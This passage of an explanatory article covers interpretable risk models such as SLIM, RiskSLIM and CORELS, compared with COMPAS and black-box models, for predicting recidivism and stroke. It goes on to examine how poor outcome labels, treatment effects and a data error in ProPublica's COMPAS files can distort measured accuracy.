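The number *C* sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter table. With about 22,500 people in the training data and *C* at 0.001, the method would drop a feature if that caused no more than 22 extra mistakes. The tiny penalty only breaks ties. Giving two features 2 points each can produce the same predictions as giving them 1 point each, and the penalty makes the method choose the smaller numbers.

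In the recidivism study, Zeng and colleagues set *C* low enough that it never reduced accuracy. They kept the tables short by allowing at most eight features, roughly the number of things a person can keep in mind at once, and restricted points to whole numbers from −10 to 10.

They also gave different weights to the two kinds of mistake. If a missed arrest counts three times as much as a false alarm, SLIM will produce a table that flags more people than if the two counted equally. Because the table gives only a yes or a no, someone must decide how bad each mistake is before the computer builds it, while users of the Public Safety Assessment can choose their thresholds afterwards.

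There are about 10^19 ways to choose eight features out of 48 and give each of them points, so the computer can't try them all. Instead, it uses integer programming, a family of methods for finding the best whole-number solution. The solver divides the possible tables into groups and calculates, for each group, an error rate that no table in it can beat. This is easy if the points are temporarily allowed to be fractions. If that rate is higher than the error rate of the best table found so far, the solver can discard the whole group without checking each table in it.

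The same calculation shows how much room for improvement remains. If the best table so far has a value of 0.32 on the sum above, and no table in the remaining groups can have a value below 0.31, then no table can improve on the best one by more than 0.01. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has proved that the table is the best possible. The proof covers only tables of the permitted form and the people in the training data, so it does not guarantee accuracy for anyone else.

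Some errors are unavoidable. If ten prisoners have identical records and six of them are later arrested, every model that uses those records will get at least four wrong. Zeng and colleagues built this minimum into their calculation to speed it up. Even so, they stopped each main search after four hours, kept 500 of the tables found and used the solver to improve the points in each. The published tables are therefore the best they found, but may not be the best possible.

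### One table for any new arrest

Zeng and colleagues took their prison records from a US Justice Department study and turned each one into 48 yes-or-no features covering age, sex, time served, misconduct in prison, drug and alcohol abuse, and earlier arrests and sentences. They predicted six outcomes. The table for the broadest of these, an arrest for any offence within three years, uses five features:

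| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 2 |
| An earlier arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No earlier arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The table predicts "arrest" for a total of 2 or more points. A man released at 45 with six earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, has 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, so the table predicts an arrest. If all six had been for felonies, he would have 1 point and the table would predict "no arrest". This is hard to defend as a judgement about him, since the more serious record gives the lower score. The table is short enough that a defence lawyer could notice this quickly.

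The points in the table amount to three rules. The table predicts an arrest for people released at 18 to 24 if they have any earlier arrests, at 25 to 39 if they have at least five, and at 40 or over if they have at least five and one was for a misdemeanour. The same model can therefore be written as a score table or as a decision list.

Among prisoners kept aside for testing, the table flagged 76.6% of those whom police arrested again and wrongly flagged 44.5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such prisoners, police would arrest 590 within three years. The table would flag 452 of them, along with 182 of the other 410. It would classify about 68% of the prisoners correctly, compared with 59% for a rule that predicted an arrest for everyone. Zeng and colleagues think tables like this one may suit screening, a much less demanding use than sentencing.

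### How SLIM compared with other methods

The researchers compared SLIM with eight other methods on all six outcomes. They ran each method with 19 weightings of the two kinds of mistake, which made 1,026 models. The table gives the AUC on the prisoners in the test set.

| Arrest within three years for | Share arrested | SLIM | Best other method | Random forest | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
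| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SLIM stayed within 0.02 of the best method for every outcome except murder and manslaughter. Only about 80 such cases occurred among the test prisoners, too few to measure the gap precisely. For the rarer outcomes, CART often predicted that nobody would be arrested, and the random forest also did badly. The best method was usually boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

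These figures make SLIM look better than it should, for two reasons. First, its AUC comes from a set of tables, one for each weighting, while a parole board would adopt a single table. Second, the yes-or-no features reduced the accuracy of some of the other methods. When Zeng and colleagues supplied exact ages and numbers of arrests instead, boosting and random forests both reached an AUC of 0.75 for any arrest, 0.03 higher than SLIM.

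A comparison with other models that a person could read is more informative. Limited to eight features, the lasso scored 0.70 for any arrest and CART 0.66, against 0.72 for SLIM. The lasso runs in seconds, while SLIM takes hours to score about 0.02 higher and produce whole-number points. The extra computing may still be worthwhile for a table that officials will apply to thousands of people, since it is needed only once.

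The researchers left race out of the inputs. When they added it, accuracy hardly changed. They could also predict a prisoner's race from the other features much better than by guessing, though far from perfectly, so those features still contain some information about race.

### What later methods added

Letham and colleagues published their results in 2015, and Zeng and colleagues published theirs, on prisoners released in 1994, in a journal in 2017. Both sets of results are best read as products of their time, and researchers have since removed several limitations of the two methods.

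Sampling gives no way to tell how far the chosen decision list is from the best one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* with an algorithm called CORELS, which discards groups of lists much as an integer-programming solver discards groups of tables. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. On ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of three rules, which predict recidivism within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Angelino and colleagues report that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

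*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to rules that another program has collected in advance. CORELS finds the best ordering of those rules, so if a useful rule is missing from the collection, the list will lack it too.

The main advance in score tables was to predict a risk instead of a yes or no. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presented RiskSLIM, which keeps the whole-number points but fits them so that the logistic formula converts the total into a probability. Officials can then choose a threshold after seeing the risks. Wang and colleagues later used RiskSLIM on records from Kentucky. For drug offences and for violence within two years, all five overlapping samples of the data produced the same table, which suggests that the points did not depend on who happened to be in the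 sample.

RiskSLIM becomes slow when there are many features, but FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes only minutes on a laptop. It first finds many good models with few features and fractional weights. It then multiplies each set of weights by various numbers before rounding, which better preserves the differences between weights. For example, 1.45 and 0.87 both round to 1, but when tripled to 4.35 and 2.61 they round to 4 and 3. The user receives several tables of similar accuracy and can reject any that make no sense, such as one that gives prisoners a lower risk score for having felonies instead of misdemeanours.

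Newer work also changes what the computer optimises. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes a way to choose points by how useful the resulting decisions are, which makes the balance of benefit and harm part of fitting the model.

Decision lists have also changed. In the stroke list, the risk rises slightly from step 4 to step 5, so a reader can't assume that the patients at highest risk come first. In a falling rule list, the risk can never rise from one step to the next. Zeng and colleagues included one that predicts any arrest. Its predicted risk starts at 83% for people released at ages 18 to 24 with five or more earlier arrests and ends at 21% for people who fit none of the rules. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to trees that branch only where this improves the predictions enough. Its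 algorithm also returns all the trees that are nearly as good as the best, so that doctors can compare them.

A better search does not always produce a much better model. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports that once researchers could calculate the best possible model, they saw that greedy methods had often found it or come close. But CART, a greedy method, failed on rare crimes, so it isn't safe to assume that a greedy method will come close. A certificate of optimality lets a court or hospital check whether it did on its own data.

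## Do more complex models predict better?

In the tests in the previous section, the short models usually came within about 0.02 of the best black box, which gives little support to the common assumption that a model must be hard to follow to be accurate. But the inventors of the short models ran those tests, and they compared their models mostly with other computer methods, while a court wants to know whether a new model beats the instrument it already uses.

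### Volunteers against COMPAS

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, compared COMPAS with untrained people. Dressel and Farid gave 400 online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions included age, sex, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. Each volunteer judged 50 defendants, and 20 volunteers judged each defendant.

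The average volunteer was right about 62% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. A majority vote of the 20 volunteers was right 67% of the time, and so was a logistic regression with just two features, age and number of earlier convictions. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time.

A criminal record contains only a little information about whether someone will reoffend, and the predictions of a volunteer, a two-feature regression and a commercial product all use most of it. Critics of COMPAS took the tie as proof that it was worthless, but this explanation is more accurate. The tie is also less surprising if COMPAS has only six inputs, as equivant maintains.

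A later reply was that the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas judges rarely find out. A team that included the psychologist Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was larger when people got no feedback and, as Wang and colleagues also note, when more risk factors were available.

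Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence comparing human and algorithmic predictions mixed. In experiments, humans and algorithms get the same facts, but these leave out much of what a judge sees in court. In studies of real decisions, judges have that information, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Florida and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues compared readable models, black boxes and two instruments in use on the same defendants. They had records of 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of new charge, each within six months and within two years, and tested every model on people it had not learned from. These are the AUCs for a new charge of any kind within two years:

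| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – |

The explainable boosting machine fits a curve for each feature, showing how much each value adds to the risk, and includes interactions between a few pairs of features. Additive stumps is a logistic regression on yes-or-no steps, such as "at least three earlier arrests". The Kentucky version has 28 steps based on 14 features.

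In Kentucky, the best readable model's AUC was within 0.01 of the best black box's. In Broward County, the sample was so small that AUCs varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next, so most of the ranking could be due to chance. Rudin is also an author of this study, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Tollenaar and van der Heijden that found no clear advantage for black boxes.

The result depends on which models count as interpretable. Wang and colleagues count the explainable boosting machine, although it can have a separate curve for each of about 40 features. They class logistic regression as a black box when it has many features. A judge could look up any of the boosting machine's curves but couldn't work out a score by hand. RiskSLIM scores can be worked out by hand, but in Kentucky the model's AUC was 0.05 lower than that of boosted trees, which means it ranked about five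 fewer pairs of defendants correctly out of every 100.

RiskSLIM's Kentucky table loses the 0.05 because it uses only the number of earlier arrests that led to a conviction. It gives one point for at least two such arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. The risk is 1/(1 + e^−(points − 2)), which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. The model can't separate people with the same number of points.

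That count still ranked Kentucky defendants about as well as the Public Safety Assessment. The comparison slightly disadvantages the assessment, which predicts new arrests before trial, whereas the Kentucky data recorded new convictions over a fixed period. COMPAS was at a similar disadvantage, because Northpointe seems to have developed its scores for people on parole and Broward County used them before trial. Neither instrument gives a court much reason to accept secrecy for the sake of accuracy.

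### Moving a model to another place

Courts often buy a model that someone built elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested how well models work in a new place by training them in one place and using them in the other, with only the features that both sets of records contained. The table again shows results for predicting any new charge within two years.

| Model | Broward model in Broward | Kentucky model in Broward | Kentucky model in Kentucky | Broward model in Kentucky |
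|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

An imported model did worse than a local one of the same type in every case, by 0.03 to 0.12. That loss is usually larger than what a court would lose by choosing a readable model over a black box. In both places, a local RiskSLIM table ranked people slightly better than imported boosted trees. But the simpler models did not transfer better. RiskSLIM lost about as much as the others, and the single tree lost the most in Kentucky.

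One reason is that age is related to risk differently in the two places. In Broward County the risk of a new charge was highest between ages 18 and 29, while in Kentucky it was highest in the early to mid-thirties. RiskSLIM's general table for Broward County adds a point for being 31 or younger, and the Kentucky table does not use age.

Part of the loss comes from the design of the test. The Broward data counted any new charge, while the Kentucky data counted only charges that led to a conviction. The Broward models were also trained on fewer than 2,000 people. The Broward logistic regression had an AUC of 0.669 in Broward and 0.664 in Kentucky, so its performance barely dropped. It fell behind in Kentucky because a model trained on far more Kentucky records could do better there.

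A model built in Kentucky would also tend to give Broward defendants risks that were much too low. This problem is more serious, and the AUC does not detect it because it measures only how well a model ranks people. About 45% of the Broward defendants had a new charge within two years, compared with 20% of those in Kentucky, again partly because of the different labels. Wang and colleagues recommend building models for each place and updating them regularly. Where a county has too few cases, they suggest that the state build the model.

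### Violence models with AUCs up to 0.99

Reported accuracy can vary widely between studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine instruments used in sentencing that found AUCs from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. Among studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57–0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

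Machine learning appears to do much better in *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025), a review of 38 studies of black-box models that predict violence by offenders, patients and others. The review found AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. An AUC of 0.99 would mean that violence is almost entirely predictable, which is not credible without a test on new people. Only three of the studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and one of those found that its model did not transfer well.

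Most of the high figures probably come from overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data as if they were general. A common safeguard is to check how many people with the outcome there are per feature. A study with 60 violent people and 30 features has only two per feature, so some features will match the violent group by chance. Guidelines recommend at least 20 per feature for complex methods. Half of the 40 models had fewer than 10, and only six had more than 20. Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias. Where a study tried several models, they recorded the one with the best results, which pushes the figures up further.

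Their review leaves out simpler models, so it can't show whether the black-box models were needed. They advise using black-box models only for highly complex data. Five of the studies did use such data, in the form of text from police reports or medical records. A points table can't use that text directly.

Medical researchers have found a similar pattern with ordinary patient records. *A systematic review of machine learning models for predicting outcomes of stroke* (Wang, Kiik and colleagues, 2020) covers models that predict outcomes such as death or disability after a stroke. Twelve studies compared machine learning with regression. Machine learning did better in six, regression did better in one, and there was no significant difference in the other five. The typical study had only 475 patients, so even the six results in favour of machine learning need checking on larger samples.

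### Why the AUC stays well below 1

The imagined model in the first section gave 100 people risks of 15%, 30% or 50%. Every risk was exactly right, yet the AUC was only 0.69. Among 30 people who each have a 50% chance of arrest, about half will be arrested. If nothing known beforehand distinguishes them, no method can reliably rank the people who will be arrested above those who won't.

A new fact can raise the limit. Suppose a fact known on the day of release divides those 30 people into 15 with a risk of 80% and 15 with a risk of 20%. The AUC rises to 0.74. A more complex model of the old facts can match this only if some combination of them contains the missing information. A simple model usually captures most of the information in a handful of features such as age and past arrests. It misses more in records with thousands of entries per patient or in recordings of the heart.

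Even a model that gave each person exactly the right risk would have an AUC below 1, because outcomes also depend on what happens after the prediction. A released prisoner may find a job, start drinking again or move to a street that police patrol more often, and a patient may develop atrial fibrillation or start taking an anticoagulant. If people's true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, such a model would have an AUC of 0.83.

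If later events matter this much, short-term predictions should be better than long-term ones. This pattern held in Kentucky but not in Broward County. In Kentucky, the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.785 for any new charge within six months and 0.759 within two years. For violence, the AUCs were 0.847 and 0.784. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two-year predictions were worse because treatment programmes had more time to change people, but they did not test this.

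### Predicting strokes from a heart recording

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. A ten-second recording from the usual 12 angles can contain 60,000 readings, and no single reading is much use for predicting stroke. A doctor can measure a few known shapes in the recording by hand and use those measurements in a regression, but the regression then ignores the rest of the recording.

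Mahajan, Pace and colleagues (2026), in *ECG Signatures and Long-Term Ischemic Stroke Risk*, used the whole recording. They trained a convolutional neural network on 101,496 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. This type of model searches for short patterns along the trace and combines them into larger ones. The network estimates the probability of ischaemic stroke, the kind that a blockage causes. A standard survival regression combines that probability with age and sex to give a ten-year risk. The researchers call the result ECG2Stroke.

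They tested the model on 4,771 other patients at the same hospital and nearly 99,000 at two more hospitals. The AUC was 0.795 at the first hospital and 0.774 and 0.772 at the other two. This drop is small compared with the one between Florida and Kentucky, but all three hospitals are in Boston.

Among patients with enough data for both, ECG2Stroke predicted stroke only slightly better than the revised Framingham stroke profile, which uses facts such as age, blood pressure and medical history. The AUCs were 0.791 and 0.779 in one comparison and 0.745 and 0.728 in the other. The main gain is convenience, because a hospital could run the model on recordings it already has, whereas doctors often skip the existing scores because they are cumbersome to calculate, as Mass General Brigham's *AI Model Predicts 10-Year Stroke Risk Based On Routine Cardiology Test* explains. The researchers still want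 to test the model on patients as they come in for care.

These AUCs are higher than the 0.68 to 0.78 for atrial fibrillation in the previous section, but the patients were different. The Boston patients' ages varied widely around an average of 57, and it is easy to rank an 80-year-old man's stroke risk above a 35-year-old woman's. Patients with atrial fibrillation are mostly older and already at raised risk, so they are harder to rank.

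Calibration is also weaker than it first appears. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was half a percentage point at one outside hospital and 2.6 points at the other. Only about 4% of patients at the second hospital had a recorded stroke during the ten years, so an error of 2.6 points could easily move a patient across a treatment threshold.

The recording seems to contain information that the usual score lacks. The network's predictions depended heavily on the P-wave, the part of the trace that comes from the heart's upper chambers, where atrial fibrillation starts. These predictions were strongly associated with strokes from clots that form in the heart, but not with other strokes. Anticoagulants can prevent strokes from such clots, so the predictions could help a doctor choose a treatment as well as estimate a risk.

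Other researchers have found the same link with a different method. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* describes models that estimate the size and function of the heart's upper left chamber, which normally requires a heart scan. The models needed an adjustment for voltage but no retraining when applied to two outside groups of patients. Heart models work better in new places than recidivism models do, perhaps because a voltage means much the same in every hospital, while an arrest depends on the local police. But the models' estimates were sometimes no more strongly linked to later illness than conventional measurements were, so a hospital should check whether a few measurements of the electrocardiogram's shape would be enough before it adopts a neural network.

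The largest reported gain comes from a small study in India. *Integration of clinical data with scanned ECGs using deep learning methods* describes a model that predicts stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation from ordinary medical facts and scans of paper ECGs. Its AUC for stroke within a year was 0.816, compared with 0.666 for CHA2DS2-VASc, and it also beat machine learning on the medical facts alone. But only 25 of the 631 patients had a stroke, and the 95% interval for the model's AUC ran from 0.704 to 0.914, so its true advantage over CHA2DS2-VASc could be large or very small.

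### Predicting strokes from DNA

DNA is another input that no bedside score could handle, but it doesn't always require a black-box model. The usual method, a polygenic risk score, adds up a weight for each genetic variant, like a points table with up to millions of rows. A neural network could help if variants act in combination, which a sum would miss.

In *MetaGeno*, a group at the University of Technology Sydney (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict stroke. The model used genetic variants linked to stroke and five related conditions, such as high blood pressure. Its AUC was 0.809 in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and 0.764 in an American one.

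A newer model from the university, published in September 2026, uses 477 genetic markers and family history. EconoTimes' *Australian AI Model Leads Ischemic Stroke Risk Comparisons* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.747 to 0.811 in the UK Biobank, depending on the comparison group, and 0.725 in the American data. These AUCs were the highest of any model tested in each setting.

Those AUCs measure how well the model separates people who have had a stroke from people who have not. The rate of new strokes in the highest-scoring group was only 1.21 times the rate in the lowest. Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia develop AI tool to assess stroke risk* (2026) gives the difference as 22%.

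The two results are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.81 for future strokes would require the stroke rate to be multiplied by about 3.5 for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that the score rises. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier polygenic score, built from more than three million variants, for which the rate was multiplied by 1.26. By the same calculation, that score has an AUC of only about 0.56. The new model's high AUCs may therefore be largely due to the choice of comparison groups, and they are a poor guide to how well it would predict strokes in healthy people.

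DNA also stays the same while a person's risk changes. The Sydney team is working on a model that adds health surveys and scans. For now, a blood pressure reading may be more useful than DNA, since high blood pressure adds a point to the CHADS2 score, and each extra point was associated with a stroke rate about 1.5 times as high.

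## Do the data record what the models are meant to predict?

Every accuracy figure so far compares a prediction with a record, such as an arrest or a diagnosis. If the records are wrong about who committed crimes or had strokes, a model can match them closely and still be wrong about the people. Testing the model on new people won't reveal this if their outcomes are taken from the same kind of record.

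### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

An arrest depends on the police as well as on the suspect. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people released into each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model trained on arrests will predict twice the risk for people in the first neighbourhood, although they offend no more often. It will also be perfectly calibrated when checked against arrests, because its predictions match the arrest rates in both neighbourhoods.

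Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model may not help much. Most instruments count earlier arrests or convictions, and a man whom police watched closely has more of them. If police still watch him closely, he'll have more arrests in future too. The model then seems accurate partly because it predicts how closely police will watch him.

Using the model can widen the gap. If a high score brings closer supervision, officers will notice more of that person's offences, and the next version of the model will be trained on the extra arrests. Singh and Castillo give this feedback as one reason not to train a model on rearrests. They also object that an arrest is made before a court has examined the evidence. Convictions are a better label for that reason, but they still miss crimes that police don't detect.

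### Labelling 17,542 releases in Catalonia

RisCanvi, the instrument used in Catalan prisons, has a stricter label. A former prisoner counts as a recidivist only if he commits a new crime within five years of release and goes to prison for it. Going back to prison isn't enough, because courts are slow and a man may finish one sentence and then be imprisoned for a crime he committed before that sentence began.

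Officials worked out these labels by hand. The work was slow and prone to error, and they did it so irregularly that RisCanvi often lacks recent training data. Singh and Castillo translated the legal rules into an algorithm, which goes through a released person's court cases in these steps:

1. Skip the case that led to the sentence he has just finished.
2. If another case ended in a conviction, find the earliest crime in it that he committed after his release. If there is none, ignore the case.
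3. If a court has ordered his detention before trial, use the date of the detention.
4. Ignore all other cases.
5. Take the earliest date found. If it is less than five years after the release, label him a recidivist.

Suppose a man leaves prison in March 2012. In 2013 he goes back for a burglary he committed in 2010, and in 2016 a court imprisons him for a theft he committed in January 2015. Only the theft counts as recidivism, because he committed it two years and ten months after his release. Without the theft, he would count as a non-recidivist even though he returned to prison within a year or so.

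Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked a random sample of the algorithm's labels and explained each mistake. Singh and Castillo then corrected the rules and repeated the process until the algorithm's labels agreed completely with the researchers' judgments. The finished algorithm also reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. Singh and Castillo applied it to the later years as well, which produced a dataset of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. The recidivism rate in the new dataset was 39%.

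The agreement is good evidence that the algorithm follows the department's rules, but it can't show that the rules find everyone who reoffends. They miss undetected crimes, crimes punished with a fine, and presumably crimes by people who move abroad and go to prison there. A crime late in the fifth year may not have reached a verdict when researchers collect the data. The rule about detention before trial catches some of those cases early, but in Singh and Castillo's condensed version, it can also label a man a recidivist before a court has convicted him.

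### The strokes that reach a medical record

A stroke appears in a medical record only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor recognises it and someone enters the right code. People who have severe strokes usually go to hospital, but those who have mild ones may not, especially if the symptoms fade by the next morning.

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used emergency department patients' records to predict who would soon be diagnosed with a stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as doctors would expect, but also an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis.

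A colon cancer screening probably doesn't lead to a stroke. These entries more likely identify people who readily go to the doctor, including for things that others ignore or put off. When such people have a stroke, it is more likely to be recorded.

A health system that used this model to decide whom to offer preventive treatment would favour patients who already get a lot of care. Someone who avoids doctors would seem to be at low risk partly because nobody had diagnosed his earlier strokes. He would not be offered treatment, whereas a heavily policed defendant gets too high a score and may lose some of his freedom.

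The data can also count an old stroke as a new one, much as a return to prison can be for an old crime. Doctors may enter the code for a past stroke again at a follow-up appointment. This may partly explain why the stroke list of Letham and colleagues gives patients with signs of an earlier stroke a 47.8% chance of having another within a year. A researcher would have to read a sample of the medical notes to find out whether it does.

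### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes are missing from the records because officials or doctors acted to prevent them. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime if released. Researchers usually train pretrial models on the people whom judges released, who may differ from those who were jailed in ways that aren't recorded in the files.

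Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. In court, the judge learns that 50 have a stable home and 50 don't. If released, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second would be arrested again. The judge releases everyone with a stable home and ten of the others. Of these 60 people, 16 are arrested (10 from the first group and 6 from the second), or about 27%. A model trained on these outcomes, using only the records, will give all 100 defendants a risk of 27%. If the county relied on that estimate and released everyone, 10 people from the first group and 30 from the second would be arrested, which is 40% of the defendants.

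In many courts, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' cases therefore show what happens when some of the people whom a strict judge would have jailed are released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method to study bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). The method provides no information about defendants whom every judge would jail, so a model has to extrapolate for them.

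The problem is smaller for models that predict what happens after prison, because nearly all prisoners are eventually released. Their outcomes are delayed rather than missing, although a man released at 45 may behave differently than he would have at 40.

Anticoagulants cause a different problem, because researchers can see what happened to a treated patient but not what would have happened without the drug. Suppose that, without treatment, patients with a certain illness have a yearly stroke risk of 6% and patients without the illness have a risk of 3%. Doctors know this, so they treat 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Suppose also that the drug prevents two thirds of strokes in the patients who take it.

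| | With the illness | Without the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk if untreated | 6% | 3% |
| Patients taking the drug | 900 | 100 |
| Strokes among them | 18 | 1 |
| Patients not taking the drug | 100 | 900 |
| Strokes among them | 6 | 27 |
| All strokes | 24 | 28 |
| Risk in the records | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A model that ignores treatment will learn that the illness slightly lowers the risk of stroke, when it actually doubles the risk. The model's predictions would be correct as long as doctors kept treating the same people. But if they stopped giving the drug to the group that looked safer, strokes in that group would rise from 24 to 60 a year.

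One remedy is to use only untreated patients, as Gage and colleagues did to estimate the risks for CHADS2. In the table, this gives the right answers, 6% and 3%. In practice, patients who go without the drug despite a high risk are unusual. Some have refused it, and others are so frail or prone to bleeding that their doctor advised against it, so their risk may differ from that of the patients who took it.

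The percentages in Letham and colleagues' stroke list are the Medicaid patients' risks of stroke under whatever treatment they received. The study required a full year of later records, which may have excluded people who died within that year, including some who died of strokes.

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties because chance decides who goes untreated. The untreated group in SINGLE-AF had 10 strokes, a rate of roughly 0.6% a year. This is a less biased estimate of untreated risk than hospital records can give, but it covers only people with low scores who agreed to join a trial.

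### A cutoff date in the COMPAS data

Combining records can introduce errors even when officials have recorded the events correctly. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and published the data. When its reporters checked 400 of the cases, they found errors in about 4%. Many researchers have since used the files, including Dressel and Farid for their comparison with volunteers and Angelino and colleagues for their three-rule list.

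In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein identified a more serious mistake in ProPublica's dataset. To learn whether a person reoffends within two years of being scored, a researcher needs records for those two years. ProPublica had these only for people the county had scored by about April 2014. It correctly left out people with later scores and no new offence, because they still had time to commit one. But it kept people with later scores who had already reoffended, so everyone in the dataset scored after that date was a recidivist.

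Barenstein removed these 998 people, which cut the dataset from 7,214 to 6,216 and the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The correction did not change the false positive rate, because Barenstein removed only people who had reoffended. The false negative rate barely changed. ProPublica based its finding of racial bias on these two rates, so the correction does not undermine it.

Correcting the base rate substantially changes the results that depend on it. In the published data, 61% of people whom COMPAS classed as medium or high risk reoffended. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, the share falls to about 52%. The correction also affects the comparison with volunteers, because predicting that nobody would reoffend is now right 64% of the time instead of 55%, and 64% is almost as accurate as COMPAS.

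Singh and Castillo deliberately trained their models on data with a similar imbalance. They wanted to use only what was known before 2019, when some people released from 2015 to 2018 had already reoffended but none of the others had completed five years. They kept the known recidivists from those years and left out everyone else. As a result, about 55% of the releases in their training data ended in recidivism, compared with 29% of releases in 2019. They report that training only on release years with full five-year follow-up gave less accurate predictions. A model trained on the imbalanced data will tend to overpredict reoffending, but they tested theirs on everyone released in 2019, so the excess shows up as false positives. With ProPublica's data, researchers' test data also included the surplus recidivists.

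Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had explained where its records came from and published enough of them for others to check. Nobody can check one of the most popular datasets in stroke prediction this way.

### Two datasets without a source

Kaggle is a website owned by Google where people upload datasets and compete to build the best model. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for medical data there and couldn't find out where two popular datasets came from.

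The stroke dataset describes 5,110 people, 249 of whom had a stroke. It records their age, sex, blood glucose, body mass index, smoking, high blood pressure, heart disease, marital status, type of work and whether they lived in a town. Another dataset, meant for predicting diabetes, describes 100,000 people. ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian account of a report in Nature, says that the man who uploaded the stroke data called the source confidential. The uploader of the diabetes data also refused to name a source, citing privacy rules.

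*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) checked both datasets against TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Neither dataset met any of the checklist's nine items on data provenance, the record of who collected a dataset, when, where, why and how.

Missing documentation does not prove that data are invented, but the diabetes file also contains values that real patients are very unlikely to produce. According to ERR Novaator, it has only 18 different blood glucose values for 100,000 people. The file also has thousands of duplicates.

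The case against the stroke file is weaker. The main oddity is how little data is missing, since real patients miss appointments and drop out of studies. Only body mass index has blank entries, for about 4% of people, though smoking status has an "unknown" category. In a preprint quoted by Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), Gibson and colleagues wrote that both datasets were "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the abstract of the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that nobody could verify the datasets' authenticity. That doubt is reason enough not to treat patients on the basis of either dataset.

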